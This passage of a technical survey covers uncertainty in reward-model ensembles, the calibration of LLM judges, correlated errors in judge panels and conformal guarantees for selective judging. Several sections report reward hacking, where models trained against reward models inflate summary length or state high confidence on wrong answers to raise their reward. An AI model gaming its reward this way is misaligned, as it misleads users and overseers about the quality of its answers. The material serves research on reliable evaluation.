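Some of these habits exaggerate a weak pattern in the data. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the trained models wrote summaries far longer than typical examples. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members extend the same pattern in the same direction.

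The arithmetic of averages explains why agreement can be misleading. Suppose each of J members makes an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formulas

variance of the average error = 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, after centring. The two always add up to 1, the variance of a single member's error. With five members, they give:

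| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Averaging reduces only the part of the error on which the members differ, and disagreement measures only that part. As the shared error grows, the average gets worse and the members' scores differ less. In the last row, a developer who used the spread of the scores as an error bar would expect an error of about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08), but the typical error of the average is 0.96. Adding members does little to reduce the shared error. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of even 100 members has an error variance of 0.505, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5.

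These formulas describe averages over many responses, so a single response with unusually high disagreement within one ensemble may still deserve suspicion, especially if it exploits one member's weaknesses. This fits the earlier result from Bukharin and colleagues that disagreement was a good guide to quality on adversarial responses but not on ordinary ones.

Measured correlations between real evaluators are high. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. They also tested whether a better way of combining scores could make up for this correlation. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five evaluators chose one answer per problem.

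| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the correlations between errors | 10.8% |

The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single problem, so no rule was measurably better than the mean. But ensembles of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator (95% interval, 0.3 to 5.8). They also overestimated the winning answer less. The test was hard for any rule because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and it produced no correct answer to most of the problems.

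Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can never be detected from the scores alone. Suppose all five members of an ensemble give answers with lists an extra point. The scores, and therefore the disagreement, would be exactly the same whether lists make answers better by that amount or every member has the same bias. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a checkable answer, can distinguish the two. Using another model as the outside standard helps only partly, because its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Their estimate of 1.5 independent evaluators relies on such a model, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

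## How well calibrated are language models used as judges?

Developers often check a reward model against an LLM judge. The check is most useful if they know which of the judge's verdicts are reliable, but they cannot learn this from a verdict of A or B alone.

### Ways to read a judge's confidence

| Measure | How a developer obtains it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the judge writes its verdict | How likely the judge is to write that verdict |
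| Stated probability | Ask the judge for a percentage | The figure the judge writes when asked |
| Repeated samples | Sample, say, ten verdicts and take the share that agree | How consistent the judge is |
| Swapped order | Ask again with the responses in the opposite order | How far the verdict depends on position |
| Spread of grades | Take the judge's probabilities for each possible grade, or sample several grades | How much the judge's own grades vary |

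The token probability comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula as the probability from a score margin, with the judge's raw outputs for the two tokens in place of the scores. But the argument for calibration depends on the training loss. A reward model minimises log loss on labelled preference pairs, whereas a language model in pretraining minimises log loss on the next token of a text. If a judge has just written an explanation that favours A, the verdict "A" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the explanation is right.

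The other measures aren't guaranteed to be calibrated either. Ordinary training never compares the percentage a judge states with how often it is right. A judge that makes the same mistake in all ten samples appears 100% confident, and a narrow spread of grades may only mean that the judge repeats itself.

Judging the answers in both orders can correct for position bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *BayesJudge* that one order isn't enough to distinguish a judge's preference from its position bias, but two orders are enough if the bias is a constant shift in the log-odds. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4. Their average, 0.9, implies a 71% preference for A, and half their difference, 1.3, is the bias towards the first position. Averaging doesn't correct other errors, such as a preference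 for longer answers.

### Measured calibration

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of responses to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows seven of the models, with accuracy taken from the runs with stated percentages.

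| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0% | 18.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 34.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% |

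Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were right on 77%, 63% and 50% of the pairs. If they were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 89% for all three, so it did not indicate which judge was more accurate.

Repeated sampling made some judges more overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly the same verdict every time, so its average confidence rose to about 99% while its accuracy stayed at 64.3%. DeepSeek-R1, however, benefited, reaching 85.4% accuracy with ten samples.

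Guessing between two responses should be right half the time, so the lowest accuracies need caution. The paper does not explain why Mistral-Nemo scored 20%. If a judge had to choose the correct response in both orders to count as right, guessing would score only 25%. The ECE would then compare confidence in a single verdict with the rate of being right in both orders, which would exaggerate overconfidence.

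Tian and colleagues propose a remedy called a "fuser", a language model that reads the verdicts, explanations and stated confidence of several judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence percentage. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and the ECE was 6.4%, compared with 80.0% and 10.8% for a simple majority vote. But the result depends heavily on which model is the fuser. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser (68.6% accuracy, 21.4% ECE) than as a judge, and GPT-4o was equally accurate in both roles. Out of 350 pairs, the best fuser judged only three more correctly than DeepSeek-R1 alone did with ten samples.

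Language models that judge ordinary chat responses can be just as overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs.

| Probability given to A | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
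| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

When the token probability for A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. Verdicts for B at 97% were right about 69% of the time. The average gap over the five rows was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. (This average gives every row the same weight, however few pairs it holds, so it is not an ECE.)

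Dividing the log-odds of the token probabilities by 6 would bring the top and bottom rows within about five points of the observed rates. But the judge's probability that A is better would then never be much above 66%, because its most confident verdicts were not much more reliable than that. Discrimination was also poor in the middle rows, where A was better less often at token probabilities of 60–80% than at 20–40%. These rows probably contain few pairs, though, since most token probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

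### Why good agreement overall can hide poor choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many prompts. This correlation can be high even if the judge can't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose every response to an easy question deserves about 90 points and every response to a hard one deserves about 40. A judge that gives every easy-question response 90 and every hard-question response 40 has a correlation close to 1 with true quality, but it can only choose at random among the responses to either question.

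Landesberg found a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

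Ties made the choice harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Asking it to compare responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. However, judges made worse choices when they compared all six pairs among four responses than when they scored each response separately. With pairwise comparison, GPT-5's share fell from 80% to 69% on only 40 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts.

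As with reward models, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve a judge's choices between responses. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, the correlation across all prompts improved by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible improvement that the judges' choices captured fell slightly.

Judges can give ranges as well as scores, but their stated 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time. The width of the intervals was still somewhat informative, as it had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality lost through the judge's choice.

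### When a judge's confidence matches human disagreement

Some newer evidence is more favourable. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas asked GPT-6 Luna to play a student with a described learning style and choose between two tutors' answers. They sampled 16 verdicts for each comparison, across both orders of the answers and both ways of labelling them A and B, and averaged the log-odds. Two of the researchers then judged 204 comparisons without seeing the model's choices.

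| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | Average probability | Raters chose the favourite | Raters agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 38 | 59% | 62% | 55% |
| 70–90% | 78 | 80% | 66% | 63% |
| 90% (the maximum) | 88 | 90% | 85% | 82% |

Weighting the gaps between the third and fourth columns by the number of comparisons gives an ECE of about 0.08. The last column shows that the judge was less confident on comparisons that divided the raters. If each rater had independently chosen the judge's favourite with the stated probability, they would have agreed with each other 52%, 68% and 82% of the time, close to the observed rates.

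The method may have helped calibration. Averaging over both answer orders reduces position bias, and smoothing the sampled votes keeps every probability at or below 90%. The judge also had to predict which answer a particular student would like, whereas JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer. The test is small, neither rater was a student of the kind described, and one of them had written the student profiles. It shows that a judge's confidence can track human disagreement about teaching style, but it provides little evidence about factual errors.

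### How preference training rewards confident answers

Preference training may contribute to overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench and made two copies of each response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each copy, with one confidence level drawn at random from 0–3 and the other from 7–10. The reward model ArmoRM scored the more confident copy higher for 97% of the chosen responses and 87% of the rejected ones.

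They then gave the better response in each pair low confidence and the worse one high confidence. ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. The accuracy of Tulu-2-DPO, a model trained by direct preference optimisation, fell less, from 75% to 64%.

If a reward model gives extra points for confidence, a language model trained against it can raise its score by stating high confidence, even on wrong answers. Leng and colleagues found that two models from 2023 and 2024 stated higher confidence on a multiple-choice test of common sense after preference training than before. This may explain why judges state high percentages, but the study did not test judges directly, because the models rated their own answers instead of comparing other models' responses.

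One of the paper's two remedies trains the reward model further, so that high confidence raises the score of a chosen response and lowers that of a rejected one. With Llama-3-8B, this reduced the ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training to

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

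where r is the score without the confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a response that scores 3 gains 1.6 points by stating 90% confidence, and a response that scores −1 loses 1.6.

The bonus penalizes misplaced confidence, but it does not reward accurate percentages. Because it is linear in s, a model maximizes its expected bonus by stating 100% when it expects a slightly above-average score and 0% when it expects a slightly below-average one. A proper scoring rule would reward it for stating the true probability. The running average also pools scores from different prompts, even though typical scores vary between prompts.

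### Training a judge to give probabilities

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the November 2026 paper whose judge kept its calibration through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, takes a more direct approach. Its judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with a trained output layer that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question, without writing any text. The reward comes from these steps:

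1. Ask the judge whether the final answer to a problem is correct, once with the options in each order.
2. Average the two probabilities of "correct".
3. Multiply the log-odds of the average by 1.04 and subtract 0.56.
4. Convert the result back to a probability and use it as the reward.

The researchers fitted the two numbers in step 3 on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then kept both numbers fixed. An average of 80% becomes a reward of 71%.

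Training with this reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 competition mathematics problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards based on the correct answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. An ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with its token probabilities corrected in the same way, gave 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the judges could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that better calibration produced a better language model.

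Calibration failed when the problems changed. The researchers also trained on 1,758 problems that the language model usually got wrong. On these, the judge's probabilities averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. In the labelled data used for fitting, 36% of mathematics answers were correct. If the judge's evidence is equally strong in both settings, an answer that should get 50% in the fitting data should get only 27% on the hard problems. The two fixed numbers cannot adjust for this. The opposite effect may explain why the rewards were slightly too low on the full set of problems, where correct answers were more common.

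The same numbers worked fairly well on some other subjects but poorly on code, with an ECE of 0.142. Fitting them to 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE to 0.090. Before correction, only 74% of the programs that the judge rated above 90% were right, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it misses rare failures.

The paper also compares judges with a Bradley-Terry reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, after fitting all three to the same 100 labels. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. (Only scores within a row are comparable.)

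| Test data | Reward model | Ordinary judge | Calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, correct or not | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

After rescaling, the reward model gave the best probabilities on the two benchmarks most like its training data, and the calibrated judge gave the best on the other two. Rescaling was essential for judging single answers, because the logistic function of the reward model's raw score averaged 90% when only 47% of the answers were correct. This gap is expected, since preference training does not determine the absolute level of the scores.

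### Separating the judge's ignorance from human disagreement

A judge's 50% prediction for response A may reflect disagreement among people or uncertainty about what they think (epistemic uncertainty). *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as a small number of human labels. Suppose a judge predicts that 80% of annotators will choose A, and experience shows that its predictions should count as about five labels. If one of three real annotators chose A, the combined estimate is (5 × 0.8 + 1) / (5 + 3), or 62.5%. As more human labels are added, a smaller share of the remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

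Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases, which the judge had to predict from descriptions. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. For the aleatoric estimate, the correlations were −0.12 with error and 0.45 with randomness. The judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. It averaged 91 out of 100 on dice the judge had no information about and 0.4 on dice it knew only to be weighted, although the errors were about the same size. The judge may have been expressing confidence that equal odds were the sensible guess, rather than confidence about the die itself.

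On real data, the method did no better than a much simpler rule. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implies the second. Requesting more labels for the pairs with the highest epistemic estimate removed 83% more error than requesting them for the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as using the epistemic estimate, because the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair.

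In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal how often people consider two responses equal. If 70% choose A, there may be no ties and the true split may be 70 to 30. Alternatively, half may see a tie and choose at random in the same 70-to-30 ratio, so that only 35% really prefer A and 15% B. Labels that allow ties distinguish these cases. Their method uses such labels, together with verdicts on each pair in both orders, to estimate the ambiguity of each pair, the habits of each human rater and the position bias of each judge. On a dataset of summaries, the method's uncertainty was correlated with human disagreement.

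### What agreement among judges is worth

Some developers use several judges and treat their agreement as a measure of confidence. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are right when they share errors. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, n judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on the same kind of sentence pairs that Lail used, counting the majority answer from 100 people as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge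 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench.

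| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% for independent judges. The correlation between frontier models was about the same within one company as across several, so choosing models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Adding weaker open models did, but the three frontier models alone were still more accurate on these pairs.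 On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate than the frontier models alone (71.3% against 68.0%).

A panel can still outperform its individual members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, tested a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it beat each individual judge. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt.

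Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the samples Hossain and colleagues drew, a test that treated all votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

Collecting more votes can increase confidence in a wrong conclusion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give the example of a correct but terse program and a polished one with a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct program 62% of the time, and two general judges prefer it only 15% of the time. If all three vote equally often, the correct program wins 31% of the votes, so more votes increase confidence that the faulty program is better. Their method estimates a ranking for each judge as well as a shared one,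 which keeps the expert's disagreement visible, but a developer still has to know which judge is the expert.

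## What do conformal methods guarantee, and when do the guarantees fail?

Temperature scaling and similar corrections usually improve a model's probabilities, but they don't guarantee anything about its error rate. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by measuring how wrong the model's outputs are on labelled examples, then using those errors to build intervals or to decide when the model should abstain. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be well calibrated or the Bradley-Terry formula to hold.

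### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a model predicts how people would rate a response from 1 to 5, and a developer has 99 rated responses that were not used in training. The developer wants intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time.

1. For each of the 99 responses, compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the human rating.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
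3. Take the 90th smallest, say 1.2, as the half-width of the interval.
4. For each new response, report the predicted rating plus or minus 1.2. A prediction of 3.4 becomes the interval from 2.2 to 4.6.

If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer counts up from the smallest error and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rating, is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine examples, a 90% target requires a larger error than any in the set, so the interval has to be the whole scale.

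The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration examples and the new example does not depend on their order. This holds for independent draws from one fixed source, but fails when intervals calibrated on chat prompts are used on code.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples per set, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with 87% or 93%.

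### Average coverage can hide poor coverage on some prompts

As with calibration error, a good average can hide poor results on some kinds of prompts. If 80% of prompts are chat and 20% are code, coverage could be 90% overall but 95% on chat and only 70% on code.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI judges that grade answers about images. Separate calibration gave narrower intervals on easy tasks and better coverage on hard ones. However, each group needs its own labelled examples, and the guarantee is still an average within the group, so coverage could be 98% on simple programs and 60% on difficult ones in the same group.

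### Answering only when confidence is high

For a preference pair, conformal prediction can return a set containing A, B or both. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so coverage can be misleading. A method that returns both answers on half the pairs can reach 90% coverage while being wrong on a fifth of the pairs where it returns only one.

Selective methods instead guarantee a limit on the error rate among the pairs the model answers. The developer accepts the model's verdict when a confidence measure, such as the absolute margin, exceeds a threshold, and leaves the other pairs undecided. The developer sets the threshold high enough that the model's rate of agreement with humans on the answered pairs exceeds a target.

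For example, suppose 200 calibration pairs pass the threshold and the model is wrong on 8 of them. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use an exact upper bound, the largest error rate R for which

P(Binomial(200, R) ≤ 8) ≥ 0.05

Here the bound is about 7%. The developer can therefore claim 90% agreement with 95% confidence, but not 95% agreement, even though observed agreement was 96%. A 95% target would allow at most 4 errors in 200. Even with no errors, the developer needs at least 29 answered pairs to support a 90% target and 59 to support a 95% target.

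A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one might pick one that passed by luck. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold and lower it in steps, stopping before the bound exceeds the permitted error. This procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

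This procedure uses only the order of the margins, so rescaling them doesn't change which pairs pass. Even a badly miscalibrated margin can therefore support a valid guarantee, but it must separate correct judgments from errors well for many pairs to pass. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B as a judge on MT-Bench. The judge's stated percentages were better calibrated than its token probabilities averaged over both answer orders (ECE of 0.114 versus 0.174), but they were no help in finding errors (AUROC of 0.45 versus 0.78).

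### How many pairs do selective judges answer?

Jung and colleagues tested their method with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, which are now several generations old. The method sends each pair to the cheapest judge first, then to a stronger one if confidence is too low. It measures confidence by prompting the judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities. They used 500 calibration pairs, allowed a 10% chance of missing the target, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

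On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the judges answered 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of runs. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, they answered 63.2% of pairs with an average agreement of 85.8%, and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs when it had to answer every pair. With a threshold set from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, GPT-4 met the target in only 54.4% of runs.

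The judges tended to leave out pairs that also divided people. In a separate check on Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority's favourite on pairs the judges answered, compared with 82% on pairs they left out.

Badshah and colleagues use a more permissive rule. They accept the loosest threshold at which the calibration pairs that pass it satisfy

Σ (error − α) ≤ −1

where "error" is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, and α is the permitted error rate. With 8 errors in 200 and α = 5%, the sum is 8 × 0.95 − 192 × 0.05 = −2, so this rule accepts the 95% target that the upper bound rejected. It aims to keep the error rate at or below α on average over many calibration sets, so individual sets may exceed it. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that this happens with the set a developer actually has.

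The table shows the share of pairs answered when the permitted error rate is 10%. Each benchmark supplied 2,000 pairs, half of them for calibration.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error rate on answered pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Models answered a smaller share of pairs when the permitted error rate was lower or the pairs were harder. With 5% permitted, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 7.2% of the MT-Bench pairs. With 10% permitted, Qwen2.5-14B answered 11.4% of the JudgeBench pairs.

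The paper reports that Jung and colleagues' method answered only 17% to 23% of the MT-Bench pairs. But the older method had to meet the stricter guarantee and also used a vote among five samples with only three levels of confidence, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The proof of the permissive rule also has a gap. It treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs at the chosen threshold, although the developer chose that threshold using only the calibration pairs. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence. If its ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which has a 28% chance, the sum reaches −1 and the rule accepts a threshold for α = 10%. The judge's accepted verdicts are still wrong 12% of the time, so the average error exceeds the target. The gap made no visible difference in the experiments,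 where confidence did help to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Incorrect calibration labels can also make the rule too cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Qwen2.5-32B answered 5.4% of MT-Bench pairs, down from 50.6%, and its true error rate fell to 0.6%. Systematic label errors that the judge also makes are more dangerous, because they make the judge look more accurate than it is, so the threshold will be too low.

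None of these experiments used the margins of a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the procedure would be the same.

### Choosing among more than two responses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend selective judging to prompts with 5 to 20 responses. First, they use conformal prediction to make a shortlist. On each calibration prompt, they record where the judge ranked the response that people preferred. If the judge's top three included that response often enough to meet a 90% target, the shortlist for every new prompt is its top three. The judge then picks a response from the shortlist if that response's lead over the others is large enough, and otherwise abstains.

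If the shortlist contains the preferred response 90% of the time, and the judge picks correctly from those shortlists 90% of the time, overall agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred response more often on the prompts the judge answers. The researchers tested this on their data, but exchangeability doesn't guarantee it.

With ten responses per prompt and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the best version answered 64% to 72% of prompts on four datasets. Its average agreement was 88% to 90%, compared with 54% to 60% when the judge had to answer every prompt. It met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs.

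The reported advantage over simpler methods is less certain. According to the paper, single-stage selection met the target in only 48% to 79% of runs, because higher confidence no longer reliably meant lower error when there were many responses. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about pairs and addresses it with a separately trained confidence estimator. But testing thresholds in a fixed order remains valid even if error doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises, so the procedure should stop early and answer fewer prompts rather than miss its target more often.

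Some of the figures are also inconsistent. With Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, single-stage agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet the paper says it reached 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of runs could have reached 81%.

### Intervals for judges' grades

Conformal intervals can also show how precise a judge's grades are. Sheng and colleagues tested nine methods on judges that grade from 1 to 5, so the widest possible interval has a width of 4. The table gives the interval width and coverage for three methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a coverage target of 90%.

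| Task | Asymmetric CQR | R2CCP | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 1.25 (95%) | 0.69 (91%) | 0.67 (89%) |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.91 (94%) | 2.62 (90%) | 2.41 (83%) |
| Reasoning (CosmosQA) | 3.90 (99%) | 2.96 (86%) | 2.54 (73%) |
| Reasoning (DROP) | 3.91 (99%) | 2.43 (85%) | 1.86 (69%) |

For reasoning, the first method reached its target, but its intervals covered nearly the whole scale and so gave almost no information about quality. The other two gave narrower intervals but missed the target. Sheng and colleagues suggest this is because each reasoning dataset has only about 200 examples. A small calibration set should make coverage vary from run to run, but it shouldn't lower the average, since the guarantee holds for any number of examples. Average coverage of 69% over 30 runs suggests a problem in how the method was fitted or applied.

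Extending each interval to the nearest possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4, helped in most cases. The interval's midpoint was also a better estimate than the judge's own grade. For summary fluency, using the midpoint reduced GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.9 to 0.44, largely by correcting a consistent bias.

Kumar and colleagues found even wider intervals for judges of answers about images. After the intervals were rounded to whole ratings, two of the eight methods returned 1 to 5 for every answer, which gives 100% coverage but no information. With R2CCP, the average width ranged from 2.08 for judging visual appeal to 3.50 for questions about infographics. Each answer had only one human rating, so some of the width probably comes from differences between annotators.

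Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities were overconfident, with more than 99% on a single grade in 83% of cases, but its intervals were the narrowest of the three judges tested, with a width of 2.85. The small probabilities it gave to the other grades still helped predict the human rating.

A comparison between two grades can be reliable even when the interval for each grade is wide, because an error that affects both grades equally cancels out in the difference. An interval for the margin would need calibration data on differences between ratings.

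*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines intervals from several judges by averaging their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. It then widens the result using separate labelled examples, and this step provides the coverage guarantee. For the reasoning datasets, that step uses only about 20 examples, so the true coverage could easily be 6 points above or below its average.

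### A reward model that outputs intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build conformal intervals into a reward model called UARM. Instead of one score, it predicts several quantiles of the human rating, such as the levels that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings fall below. The training loss for the quantile at level τ is

τ × max(0, rating − prediction) + (1 − τ) × max(0, prediction − rating)

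For the 90% quantile, the loss for predicting one point too low is nine times the loss for predicting one point too high. The loss is therefore lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.

The quantiles divide the scale into bins that should be equally likely to contain the rating. For each calibration example, the researchers try the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest pair of neighbouring bins, and so on, and record how many bins they need to cover the human rating. With 99 examples and a 90% target, they take the 90th smallest count. A new response's interval covers that many bins, and it is wider when the predicted quantiles are further apart.

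This requires numerical ratings, because the researchers have to check whether the true value falls inside the interval, and a label showing only that A beat B gives no such value. They used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

The intervals are meant to reduce the influence of uncertain scores in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance and multiplies the advantage by

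signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus their average noise variance. The remaining, signal-only standard deviation also replaces the ordinary one in the advantage.

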